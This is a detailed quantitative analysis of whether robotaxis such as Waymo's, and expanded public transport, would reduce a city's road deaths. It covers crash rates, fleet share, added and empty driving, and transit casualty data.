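The 95% reduction in deaths and serious injuries together does not show that deaths alone fell by as much. By Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes are among its three crashes of that severity, whereas human drivers have about ten such crashes for every fatal one. This high share of fatal crashes may be bad luck, or the cars may prevent serious injuries better than they prevent deaths, since a careful car can do little when a speeding driver hits it from behind. In all three fatal crashes, another driver or rider set off the collision.

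Other evidence points towards a real reduction. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is the company's own simulation, but the results fit what is known about the causes of road deaths, many of which involve alcohol or speeding. A city making its own estimate could reasonably assume a two-thirds cut in deaths per mile as its central case and no cut as its cautious case.

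## From safer miles to fewer deaths: fleet share and added driving

The central estimate is that Waymo's cars cut deaths per mile by two-thirds. A city's road deaths would fall by much less, because self-driving cars would replace only part of the existing driving and would add some extra driving. A short formula combines these effects.

### The formula

Count a city's road deaths today as 1. Self-driving cars take over a share s of today's driving, and human drivers keep the rest, 1 − s, at the old death rate per mile. The converted miles may then grow by a proportion g, because travel has become easier or because the cars drive empty, so that they become s(1 + g). Self-driving cars may also take on miles that were never driving before, such as former bus trips, walks and journeys nobody would have made. Call these m, again as a share of today's driving. If the death rate on every self-driving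 mile is lower by a proportion r, then

new deaths ÷ old deaths = (1 − s) + [s(1 + g) + m](1 − r)

In Zipper's example, self-driving cars are 20% safer per mile than human drivers and total driving grows by 30%. All driving becomes self-driving, so s is 1 and m is 0. The ratio is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so crashes rise by 4%.

Now suppose that only a tenth of driving switches to self-driving cars, that these cars are 80% safer per mile, and that the switched driving grows by 40%. The ratio of new deaths to old is 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.928, or 7.2% fewer deaths. Without the growth, deaths would fall by 8%. The difference is small because each added mile carries only a fifth of the old risk.

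Growth alone cancels the gain on converted miles when (1 + g)(1 − r) = 1, or g = r/(1 − r). At r = 20%, driving has to grow by 25% to cancel the benefit. At r = 68%, the IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes, it has to grow by about 210%. The share s drops out of this equation, so it affects how much deaths change, but not whether they rise or fall.

When some self-driving miles replace other ways of travelling, the same condition means that deaths fall only if miles taken over from human drivers make up more than 1 − r of all self-driving miles. That is more than a third if r is two-thirds, and more than four-fifths if r is 20%.

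The formula treats the converted miles as average miles, although a robotaxi that takes a drunk driver home replaces far more dangerous miles. It leaves out the deaths that would have happened on foot, on a bicycle or on a bus, which makes m look slightly worse than it is. It also assumes that r stays the same as s grows and that the remaining human drivers behave as before. *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026), a paper from the American transport think tank Eno Center, cites simulations in which the gains are small until self-driving cars make up about 10% of traffic. It also relays anecdotes of people driving more carefully around robotaxis, and of others overtaking them aggressively. The evidence is too weak to quantify either effect.

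### How much driving is self-driving now

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter without a human driver (El Español 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). Americans drive more than 800 billion miles a quarter, so Waymo's share is about 0.006%, or one mile in 16,000.

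Each car therefore covers roughly 50,000 miles a year. If that holds, 20,000 cars would drive a billion miles a year, or 0.03% of the national total. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers would have about 11 deaths over that distance. A two-thirds cut would save seven lives a year if every robotaxi mile replaced a mile driven by a person.

Self-driving cars make up a larger share of traffic in the cities where they are concentrated. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates for 13 metropolitan areas, including more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Truslow and Higgins report that self-driving cars drove 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022, or 0.2% of the city's traffic, which implies a total of about 3.5 billion miles. Even if all 1,200 cars stayed inside the city, they would account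 for only about 2% of its driving. The true share is lower because the service area is several times the size of the city.

Shares like these are too small to have a visible effect on a city's death toll. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) notes that crash deaths in one of Waymo's cities went from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. These figures are a fair reply to claims that robotaxis have made a whole city safer, but they are weak evidence against the cars. At s = 2% and r = two-thirds, the expected reduction in a city with 27 deaths is about a third of a death per year, far less than the ordinary year-to-year variation.

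Robotaxis mostly compete with taxis and ride-hailing, which limits how far their share of all driving can grow. In June 2025 Waymo provided 20.5% of ride-hailing trips within its San Francisco service area, 6% in Phoenix, 4% in Austin and 2.4% in Los Angeles. But Truslow and Higgins estimate that Americans use private cars about 40 times as much as taxis and ride-hailing combined. If robotaxis replaced every taxi and ride-hailing car in the country, with no added driving, s would be about 2.4%. Road deaths would then fall by 1.6%, or about 600 a year, if the drivers they replaced were as dangerous as the average driver.

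Any larger effect depends on people giving up driving their own cars for robotaxis or self-driving cars of their own. Nobody can yet buy a Level 4 car for private use, and forecasts of when people will be able to have moved later. Truslow and Higgins recall that in 2016 the consultancy McKinsey described a progressive scenario in which about 15% of the cars sold in 2030 would be fully autonomous. People in the industry who answered McKinsey's latest survey expect robotaxis to reach large scale worldwide in 2030 and private Level 4 cars to follow several years later. The market-research firm S&P Global Mobility doesn't expect cars that can drive themselves everywhere to reach the public before 2035.

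Even after private self-driving cars go on sale, they will spread slowly because cars last a long time. Truslow and Higgins put the average lifespan at 12.8 years, so owners replace at most about 8% of cars in a year. If one new car in five drove itself, the self-driving share of the fleet would rise by at most 1.6 percentage points a year and take more than six years to reach 10%. The self-driving share of miles might rise somewhat faster, since people tend to drive new cars more than old ones. Lyft paid for the Eno Center paper, which argues for keeping human drivers on ride-hailing platforms, and has an interest in forecasts of slow change, but the arithmetic of fleet turnover does not depend on that argument.

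### What people do with a car that drives itself

There are no private self-driving cars to observe, so researchers have imitated them with human chauffeurs. A chauffeur can drive the owner, run errands or take the car home without passengers, as a self-driving car could. *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues), the first attempt, followed 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and found sizeable increases in driving. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento.

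Each household got 60 hours of chauffeur service a week, for one week in 34 households and two weeks in the other nine. The chauffeur drove the family's own car, and the family still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. The researchers used a phone app and trackers in the cars to compare travel in the chauffeur weeks with travel in the weeks before and after.

Vehicle-miles rose by 60%, or by 33% without the trips in which the chauffeur was alone in the car. On most of those chauffeur-only miles, the chauffeur was going to pick someone up or returning home. Some people who normally took transit or cycled to work downtown had the chauffeur drive them, then sent the car home to avoid paying for parking. Transit trips fell by about 70%, ride-hailing trips by more than half and bicycle trips by more than a third. Walking fell by about a tenth, but that change could have been due to chance.

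Households in the lowest third for mileage drove 137% more, compared with 27% more for those in the highest third. Families with children drove 18% more, and retired people 121% more. Several retired people who had avoided driving at night or on busy roads used the chauffeur to go out in the evening and see friends. A comparison based only on deaths leaves out this benefit.

The 60% increase may be too high or too low. Half of the participants felt uncomfortable with a chauffeur in the car, and 70% thought they would have travelled more with a real self-driving car. The 60-hour limit ruled out many last-minute trips, and the study excluded households without a car, which might have added the most driving. But a third of participants said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, and a free chauffeur encourages long outings. When the researchers left out all trips that started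 or ended outside the Sacramento region, the increase fell to 44%. Six of the nine households with a second week drove less in that week than in the first.

The sample was also unusual. The researchers invited 862 households and recruited 50, but the pandemic stopped the last seven from taking part. Among the participants, 88% had a university degree, compared with 29% in the region, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. They may resemble the first buyers more than the general population.

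The table applies these results to a city where a tenth of driving switches to private self-driving cars. The 60% already includes trips previously made by transit, by bicycle or on foot, so m is zero here. A separate figure for mode shift would count those miles twice.

| Cut in deaths per mile (r) | No added driving | 33% more driving (no empty trips) | 60% more driving (with empty trips) |
|---|---|---|---|
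| None | No change | 3.3% more deaths | 6.0% more deaths |
| 20% | 2.0% fewer deaths | 0.6% more deaths | 2.8% more deaths |
| Two-thirds | 6.7% fewer deaths | 5.6% fewer deaths | 4.7% fewer deaths |
| 80% | 8.0% fewer deaths | 7.3% fewer deaths | 6.8% fewer deaths |

If private self-driving cars turn out as safe per mile as Waymo's seem to be, an increase in driving as large as in the chauffeur experiment would cancel about a third of the benefit. If they are only slightly safer than human drivers, the same increase would turn a small reduction in deaths into a rise. If driving grows by 60%, deaths per mile must fall by 37.5% to keep total deaths unchanged.

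Computer models give a similar range. Harb and colleagues list earlier studies that predicted anywhere from 1% to 79% more vehicle-miles. PTUA's *Myth*, from an Australian passengers' group that campaigns for public transport, summarises other people's models, including a forecast by the consultants Fehr & Peers of 25% to 35% more traffic. Another is a 2015 study of Lisbon by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body. It found that shared self-driving cars could do the work of the existing fleet with 80% to 90% fewer vehicles. But without good public transport, and with each car carrying one party at a time, traffic still rose by 40% to 50%, most of all on local streets.

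### Empty miles

Robotaxi driving can be studied directly because California requires operators to report their mileage. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (2026) analyses Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips, 19.3 million passengers and 86.3 million vehicle-miles. Only 53.6% of those miles had a passenger aboard.

The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to 55–57% in mid-2025, then stopped rising. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to about 2.8 as the fleet grew and cars were closer to the next customer, but miles driven between requests showed no steady trend. In September 2026 Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in California, and nearly half of its miles still had no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

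Human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty, for between 20% and more than 40% of their miles according to Truslow and Higgins. Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026) describes a report by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which shares a parent organisation with Streetsblog. According to the report, human drivers in New York cover 0.49 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, and Waymo cars in California cover 0.71. Abdelhalim's figures for Waymo work out at 0.87 for the whole period and about 0.8 for late 2025, so 0.71 may be slightly too low.

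Centrally run robotaxi fleets haven't done better than thousands of separate drivers, though many people expected them to. Abdelhalim gives one reason in Streetsblog's *Why, Robot*. Robotaxis start from depots and have to spread out across the city, whereas human drivers start from their homes and are already spread out. A larger fleet shortens the trip to each pick-up but puts more cars on the road, which cancels part of the gain.

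Parking may matter as much as fleet size. The Hunter College report found that Waymo's cars in California spend about 58% of their empty time parked. If they could park for only 25% of it in New York, where kerb space is scarce, a fleet of 2,000 would drive an extra 62,000 miles a day. Waymo replies that the share of miles its cars drive empty is falling, and that it has every reason to cut unpaid miles because it owns the cars. It also agrees that kerb parking is important, so a city that admits robotaxis can reduce their empty miles by providing parking.

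### What a robotaxi trip replaces

To compare a robotaxi with the trip it replaces, a planner has to convert crash rates from vehicle-miles to passenger-miles. Waymo's trips in California averaged 1.4 passengers. Every 100 vehicle-miles include 53.6 miles with passengers, which produce about 75 passenger-miles if trip length does not vary with group size. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million vehicle-miles then becomes 0.89 per million passenger-miles.

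A private car carrying the same 1.4 people, at the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million vehicle-miles, would have 2.69 injury crashes per million passenger-miles. The robotaxi's rate is 67% lower than that, while its rate per vehicle-mile is 82% lower than the benchmark. A ride-hailing car with New York's empty miles drives 1.49 miles for each mile with a passenger, which raises the human rate to 4.01 injury crashes per million passenger-miles. The robotaxi's rate is 78% lower than that. These figures are approximate because they combine crash rates from several cities with occupancy from California.

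The table does the same for deaths, assuming the two-thirds cut per mile.

| What the trip replaces | Human-driven miles removed per robotaxi mile with a passenger | Change in injury crashes | Change in deaths | Cut in deaths per mile needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 1.00 | 67% fewer | 38% fewer | 46% |
| Ride-hailing car | 1.49 | 78% fewer | 58% fewer | 20% |
| Bus, walk, bicycle or no trip | 0 | More | More | No cut is enough |

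The bottom row leaves out the risk on the trip replaced, which is low for buses and trains. The middle row may overstate the robotaxi's benefit, because it assumes that ride-hailing drivers are as dangerous as the average driver. Truslow and Higgins report company figures that put Lyft's death rate at 0.68 to 1.02 per 100 million miles, when the national rate was 1.33 to 1.38, and Uber's at about half the national average. If ride-hailing drivers have half the average death rate, replacing one with a robotaxi cuts deaths by about 17% instead of 58%.

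Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, raises a related problem. A regular taxi has one person in it half the time and two the other half, whereas a robotaxi is empty half the time and has one person in it the other half. The robotaxi has a third as many people aboard on average, so Koopman would expect a third as much harm to occupants even if it drove no better. Measuring harm per passenger-mile removes much of this advantage, because empty miles add no passenger-miles.

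The most important factor, then, is how many robotaxi trips replace car trips. Few studies have asked riders directly. For *Disruptive Transportation* (2017), Clewlow and Mishra of the University of California, Davis, surveyed people in seven large American metropolitan areas. They estimated that 49% to 61% of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bicycle or by transit, or not made at all.

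YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses receipts to compare 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in late 2025 with 9,493 in the same cities who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the Waymo users' total rides rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the others' fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups (13.8% and 13.2%). If Waymo had mainly taken rides from Uber, its users' Uber trips should have fallen faster. Many of the Waymo rides therefore probably replaced something else, though the receipts cannot show whether that was a private car trip, a bus trip or no trip at all. The Waymo users were also unusually heavy Uber customers who chose to switch, so other changes in their lives may have affected how often they rode.

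Uber has told investors that robotaxis have enlarged the whole market in San Francisco, and that Austin and Atlanta, where customers can order a Waymo through its app, are among its fastest-growing American areas, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Means Way Mo' Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). Uber has an obvious reason to tell shareholders that Waymo is no threat. Waymo says it wants to be an alternative to owning a car, which would be the best case for safety, since private cars make up most of the traffic. Uber and Lyft made similar promises about car ownership.

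Suppose half of robotaxi passenger-miles replace private cars and half replace trips that were not by car, in line with the lower end of the ride-hailing survey. For every 1% of the city's driving that robotaxis replace, they drive miles equal to about 3.7% of the city's current total, including empty miles. With a two-thirds cut in deaths per mile, the formula gives 0.99 + 0.037 × 0.33, or about 0.2% more deaths. With Waymo's 82% cut in injury crashes, it gives about 0.3% fewer injury crashes. The break-even cut is 73%, between the two estimates, so with this mix of trips deaths could rise or fall.

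Counting empty miles alone reduces the number of lives that 20,000 cars would save nationally from seven a year, in the simple calculation, to about two, assuming all their passengers came from private cars.

### Ride-hailing as a precedent

Ride-hailing gives some idea of how a new kind of car service affects road deaths, since it too added trips and empty miles. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about its effect on deaths. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) uses the different dates on which Uber and Lyft entered American cities to compare the change in deaths in cities that already had ride-hailing with the change in cities that did not yet have it. After ride-hailing arrived, fatal crashes and deaths were about 3% higher, both for people in vehicles and for pedestrians. Driving on arterial roads, traffic delays and new car registrations also rose, and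 the effects were larger where more people had used public transport.

Anderson and Davis, in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021), argued that the date Uber enters an area is a poor measure of how much people use it. Uber's availability explained less than 3% of the variation in ride-hailing between neighbourhoods. Using Uber's monthly trip counts for each neighbourhood, they estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%. The reductions were concentrated at night and at weekends, when more people drive drunk. Estimates based on entry dates were inconsistent and not statistically significant.

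Trip counts measure use better than entry dates do, and the timing of the reductions fits a plausible cause. But people use Uber more in neighbourhoods that are changing in other ways, and some of those changes may affect road deaths. Using entry dates avoids part of that problem but doesn't distinguish a city with a handful of drivers from one with thousands. The evidence on car ownership also conflicts. Barrios and colleagues found more new registrations, whereas Truslow and Higgins cite a study in which ownership per person fell by 3.1% on average after ride-hailing arrived.

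Robotaxis will probably both add driving, as Barrios and colleagues found for ride-hailing, and take some drunk people home, as Anderson and Davis found. If robotaxis are much safer per mile than human drivers, they should do better than ride-hailing did, whichever study is right. But their effect on deaths may take a long time to establish. Ride-hailing grew far larger than robotaxis are now, and researchers with millions of trips to study still could not agree on whether it saved lives.

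### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves of RAND asked in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) how safe self-driving cars should be before governments allow them widely. They modelled American road deaths if the cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared the result with that of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison under many assumptions about how fast the technology would improve and how quickly people would buy it.

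Allowing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term than waiting in every combination tested, in many cases by more than half a million. Over the shorter term, it saved more lives in nearly all of them. Early cars save a few lives each year from the start, and their experience on real roads helps later cars improve sooner.

Added driving weakens this argument most at the 10% threshold. If a car is 10% safer per mile, 11% more driving cancels the gain. If its owners drove 60% more, as in the chauffeur experiment, deaths on the converted miles would rise by 44%. For a car that is 75% safer, it would take 300% more driving to cancel the gain. A government that wanted to allow self-driving cars early would therefore have a stronger case if it also discouraged empty trips.

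Public reaction is another risk. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors, its owner, closed the company in December 2024. The crash did not stop Waymo from expanding, but it removed a competitor, and a worse crash could delay the whole industry.

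Events since 2017 have followed neither of the policies that Kalra and Groves compared. Waymo's cars have passed the 75% threshold for injury crashes, and perhaps come close to it for deaths, while their share of American driving is still about 0.006%. They prevent few deaths because there are so few of them. Delaying a fleet of 20,000 robotaxis by a year would lead to somewhere between two and seven more deaths nationwide if the passengers would otherwise have travelled by car, and possibly no more deaths if many would have taken the bus or walked.

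If a mature fleet of self-driving cars did half of American driving, deaths per mile on that half fell by two-thirds, and that driving increased by 60%, total road deaths would fall by 23%, or about 8,500 a year at the 2025 level. The case for moving quickly now therefore depends on whether today's small fleets make that reduction happen sooner, and by how many years.

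## Estimating what public transport saves

Switching a trip from a car to a bus or train may remove a good deal of risk from the roads, while replacing a bus trip with a robotaxi trip removes very little. The reduction depends on the death rate for each way of travelling, and published rates mostly count only passenger deaths.

### Death rates for passengers

*Is flying safer than driving?*, by the non-profit USAFacts, republishes the latest American rates from the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

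| Way of travelling | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | Passenger injuries per 100 million passenger-miles | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and light trucks | 0.53 | 42.2 | 2023 |
| City buses | 0.09 | 54.3 | 2024 |
| Urban rail (metros, light rail, trams) | 0.19 | 6.4 | 2024 |
| Amtrak and commuter trains | 0.01 | 4.9 | 2023 |

Per mile, people in cars died about six times as often as bus passengers and nearly three times as often as urban rail passengers. The death rate for commuter trains and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, is based on a single death, so one bad derailment would multiply it. Bus passengers had more injuries per mile than people in cars. Buses stop and start on city streets with people standing in the aisle, whereas much car travel is on open roads, and the transit count also includes assaults.

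An older American study, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, found that people in cars and light trucks faced 67 times the risk of bus passengers and 17 times the risk of mainline train passengers. According to the study, a driver's risk also depends heavily on their own behaviour, so someone who drives sober and wears a seat belt gains less from taking the bus than these averages imply.

### Who else dies

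The 37 bus and urban rail passengers who died in 2024 were about a tenth of the people who died in transit incidents. The Federal Transit Administration also counts people on foot, people in other vehicles and staff. It recorded 363 deaths in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended that September, and 319 in 2025 (Novak, 2026, *Safety Data Trends*). Rail accounted for 239 of the 2024 deaths and buses for 124.

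Suicides and trespassers made up 185 of the rail deaths. A safety estimate should leave these out because moving drivers onto trains would not obviously lead to more suicides, although some of the trespassers died by accident. It should also leave out the 29 people killed in assaults on rail riders, since road statistics do not count murders in cars. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Distribution of Transportation Fatalities by Mode* describes a similar mismatch, in which the transit figures include falls in stations but the road figures leave out accidents in repair garages. Subtracting suicides, trespassers and assaults leaves about 25 rail deaths in 2024.

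For buses, the important deaths are those in collisions. Edwards and Glendon (2026), in *FTA Safety Update*, report that in 2024, 30 people died in collisions between a bus and a person outside a vehicle, and 63 in collisions between a bus and a private vehicle. These 93 deaths can be compared with the distance passengers travel by bus, which the passenger death rates above imply is about 13 billion passenger-miles a year, roughly the same as on urban rail.

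The nearest equivalent for cars is the IIHS benchmark of 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million vehicle-miles on city streets.

| Way of travelling | Per 100 million vehicle-miles | People aboard, on average | Per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a human driver, city streets | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| City bus | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Urban rail (each carriage is a vehicle) | 3.2 | 17 | 0.2 |

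On this measure a bus trip is a little over twice as safe as a car trip, not six times. With 20 people aboard instead of about five, the bus's rate would be below 0.2, about the same as rail's. These figures are rough because they mix fiscal and calendar years, count deaths for transit but fatal crashes for cars, and may not cover exactly the same bus services in the numerator and denominator.

Earlier counts of all deaths also show a narrower gap between road and transit than the passenger rates do. The National Academies, which advise the US government, gave 7.8 deaths per billion passenger-miles on the roads in 2015 and 4.5 on transit. *Is Riding the Train Safer Than Driving?*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, reproduces a count by Randal O'Toole that uses road data from 2003. It gives 4.3 deaths per billion passenger-miles for buses, 6.9 for ordinary urban roads and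 3.4 for urban interstates. On these figures, moving people onto buses saves lives if they would otherwise travel on ordinary urban roads, but not if they would use interstates. Light rail had the highest rate, at 11.6, though the excerpted rates do not separate out suicides.

Trams also share streets with other traffic. Novak reports that American trains running in the street had 686 collisions at crossings in 2025, which killed 15 people.

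*Public Transit Safety* (2025), from the American Public Transportation Association, an industry group, reports that transit accounted for only 1.4% of US road and transit deaths in 2024. That doesn't show that transit is safer, because it carried only about 1.3% of road and transit passenger-miles in 2015, before the pandemic cut ridership, though the death count also includes suicides and trespassers.

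### The walk to the stop

Transit trips usually begin and end on foot, and walking is more dangerous per mile than travelling by car. Brake, a British road-safety charity, gives death rates for 2025 of 24 per billion miles for pedestrians and 2 for people in cars. At these rates, a passenger who walks a quarter of a mile at each end of a five-mile bus ride faces a risk of 12 deaths per billion trips from walking alone, compared with 10 for driving the five miles.

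That comparison slightly overstates the relative risk of taking the bus, since drivers also walk from where they park. It also leaves out the people the driver might hit. Cars hit 66% of the pedestrians who died in Britain in 2023, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024). When a driver switches to the bus, a city adding up deaths should count both the risk the driver takes on by walking and the risk they no longer impose on other pedestrians.

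### The direct saving, and who the new riders are

The simplest estimate of what transit saves is

deaths saved = passenger-miles shifted × (car death rate − transit death rate)

The invented city described earlier has one million people, who drive 5 billion miles a year, and 50 road deaths a year. If better bus service added 100 million passenger-miles a year, or 20 five-mile trips per resident, and every new rider used to drive, there would be 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 fewer deaths per 100 million passenger-miles moved to buses. The city would therefore have 0.9 fewer deaths a year, a 1.8% reduction.

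Few services draw all their new riders from cars. Tallinn, Estonia, abolished fares for its residents in 2013. Cats, Susilo and Reimal (2017), in *The Prospects of Fare-Free Public Transport*, found that public transport's share of trips then rose eight points, from 55% to 63%. Three of those points came from cars, whose share fell from 31% to 28%, and five came from walking, which fell from 12% to 7%.

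Free fares especially attract short trips that people could make on foot. Faster or more frequent buses probably attract a larger proportion of drivers than free fares do. Car trips also tend to be longer than walks, so more than three-eighths of the new passenger-miles in Tallinn probably came from car trips. But a car passenger who switches to the bus saves no car miles if the driver makes the same trip anyway.

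The table shows how 100 million new passenger-miles would change the invented city's yearly deaths, depending on where the riders come from and how the city carries them.

| Share of new passenger-miles that came from cars | Extra buses, with average loads | Spare seats on existing buses | New urban rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 fewer | 1.6 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
| Three-eighths | 0.1 more | 0.6 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
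| None | 0.7 more | No change | 0.2 more |

Filling empty seats on existing buses improves safety the most, because it adds no bus miles. Extra buses carrying five people each offset the risk they add only when about 45% of the new passenger-miles replace car travel. The calculation counts each two-vehicle crash in full against both vehicles, so it probably overstates both the risk removed with each car and the risk added by each bus. It also ignores the risk that some passengers faced when they walked or cycled instead. Even so, it suggests that a city buying bus service for safety should start with busy corridors where many people drive, and that near-empty suburban buses may not improve safety at all.

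### The indirect saving

Transit may also save lives by changing how a city grows. Frequent service makes it easier to build homes and shops close together, and households there own fewer cars and make shorter trips. People who never ride a train may drive less because they live near a station.

Todd Litman, who runs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has made this argument most fully. *To Kill Fewer People, Rely More on Transit* (2016), a post by the transit consultant Jarrett Walker on his blog Human Transit, quotes the main estimates from a report Litman wrote for the American Public Transportation Association. Litman estimates that transit's casualty rate per mile is less than a tenth of the car's, and that the casualty rate per resident in communities built around transit is about a fifth of the rate in communities built around cars. He also reports that American cities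 whose residents average more than 50 transit trips a year have about half the road death rate of cities where they average fewer than 20.

The direct saving cannot explain Litman's 50% difference. An extra 30 trips a year is about 3% of the roughly 1,000 trips an American makes. In the worked example, 20 extra trips per resident cut deaths by 1.8% at best, so 30 would cut them by less than 3%. Nearly all of the difference must come from less driving by people who are not on the bus, or from something else about those cities.

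*Quantifying Transit's Impact on GHG Emissions and Energy Use* (Gallivan and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Transportation Research Board, estimates that the denser building transit makes possible cuts driving in American urban areas by 8%, and that carrying people who would otherwise drive cuts it by 2%. Together, the two effects reduce driving by 10%, well short of half.

Cities with a lot of transit also differ from others in ways that affect road deaths. They are older and denser, with slower traffic and narrower streets. They may enforce traffic laws differently, and people who dislike driving may choose to live there. So adding New York's trains to another city would not be enough to give it New York's death rate. Following the same cities over time removes the effect of differences that don't change. *Share of Mass Transit Miles Traveled and Reduced Motor Vehicle Fatalities in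 Major Cities of the United States* (Stimpson et al., 2014) followed 100 American cities from 1982 to 2010 and found fewer deaths as transit's share of travel rose. This is better evidence than comparing cities at a single time, but a city that expands its transit may be making its streets safer in other ways at the same time.

### When the buses stop, and when the trains run late

Strikes come closer to an experiment because they halt public transport on particular days for reasons unrelated to road safety, while the streets, population and traffic laws stay the same. *When Labor Disputes Bring Cities to a Standstill* (Bauernschuster, Hener and Rainer, 2017) covers 71 one-day strikes in Germany's five largest cities between 2002 and 2011. It compares each strike day with ordinary days in the same city and with the other cities on the same day.

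During the strikes, the total time cars spent on the road rose by 11% to 13%, crashes by 14% and injuries by 20%. This is good evidence that the strikes caused the increases. Injuries may have risen faster than driving because some stranded passengers were out of practice at driving, or cycled through heavier traffic. There were too few deaths in the 71 days of strikes to show whether deaths also rose, and congestion may have prevented some by keeping speeds down.

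A strike shows what happens when a city suddenly loses its whole transit system, but not how much one more bus route would help. The five cities rely heavily on transit, so a strike in a place where few people ride would put far fewer extra cars on the road. Strikes are also too short for people to buy a car or move house. If transit shut permanently, some people who stayed at home during the strike would start driving, and the long-run effect could be larger than 20%.

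Transit can affect traffic even where few people use it. Anderson (2014), in *Subways, Strikes, and Slowdowns*, found that average delay on Los Angeles motorways rose by 47% during a 2003 transit strike. Transit riders there would otherwise drive on the most crowded roads at the busiest times. This result is better evidence about congestion than about deaths or injuries.

Late-night service should prevent more deaths per rider than daytime service, because more of the people it takes off the road are drunk. Between 1999 and 2003, Washington's Metro moved its Friday and Saturday closing time in steps from midnight to 3 a.m. Jackson and Owens (2011), in *One for the Road*, compared the newly served hours with other hours, before and after each change, in neighbourhoods with and without bars near a station.

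They found little effect across the city on drink-driving arrests or on fatal crashes involving alcohol. Near bars within walking distance of a station, drink-driving arrests fell, but arrests for other alcohol-related offences rose. Some people left the car at home, and some apparently drank more because they didn't have to drive. The comparison supports a causal effect at the neighbourhood level, but a later last train will not necessarily reduce deaths across a whole city, since some riders still have to drive home from a suburban station.

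Late-night buses in Israel had a clearer effect. Lichtman-Sadot (2019), in *Can Public Transportation Reduce Accidents?*, compared cities that introduced them at different times and found fewer crashes involving young drivers. These buses served young people who were out late and likely to drive, which may be why the result differs from Washington's.

### A bus or train trip against a robotaxi trip

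Waymo's robotaxis had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million vehicle-miles. With about 75 passenger-miles for every 100 vehicle-miles, that is 1.0 per 100 million passenger-miles. This is lower than the 1.6 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles for human-driven cars, but higher than the 0.7 for buses and 0.2 for urban rail.

The 95% range based on two crashes is about 0.1 to 3.5, so robotaxis could be safer than rail or more dangerous than human drivers. The estimated difference between a robotaxi and an average American bus is smaller than this uncertainty. The best estimate is that a full bus or a metro is about five times as safe as a robotaxi, but two crashes are too few to confirm this.

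Injury rates are hard to compare mainly because definitions differ. The Next Mile's *Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?* compared Waymo with BART, the San Francisco area's metro. BART reports an injury when someone goes for medical treatment, so the comparison uses only Waymo crashes with at least a moderate injury, about 30% of Waymo's injury crashes. After adjusting for passengers and empty miles, Waymo had 0.331 such crashes per million passenger-miles, ten times BART's 0.033 injuries and deaths. With newer figures for Waymo's injury rate and share of empty miles, the ratio is about eight.

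The writer, who works in public transport and declares a bias, excluded suicides but counted assaults, which make up most of BART's injuries. Excluding assaults too would widen BART's lead. The writer also estimated that BART prevented about 900 moderate injuries within San Francisco in 2019, against about 25 for Waymo in 2024. The estimate assumes that every passenger would otherwise have gone by car, and the difference is mostly because BART carried far more people.

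The data do not show whether buses are safer than Waymo's cars. In 2024, the two kinds of bus collision that Edwards and Glendon report injured 7,203 people, or about 0.54 per million passenger-miles. Waymo has 0.89 injury crashes per million passenger-miles counting every reported injury, and about 0.27 counting only moderate and worse ones, so the bus figure falls between them. Both buses and Waymo are well below a human-driven car's 2.69.

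### Whether robotaxis make transit unnecessary

Some people conclude that if a robotaxi is about as safe as a bus, a city no longer needs buses for safety. One reader of Human Transit added that the most dangerous parts of a transit trip are getting to the stop, waiting there and getting home from the last stop, and that a robotaxi removes all three. The British walking figures lend some support to that point.

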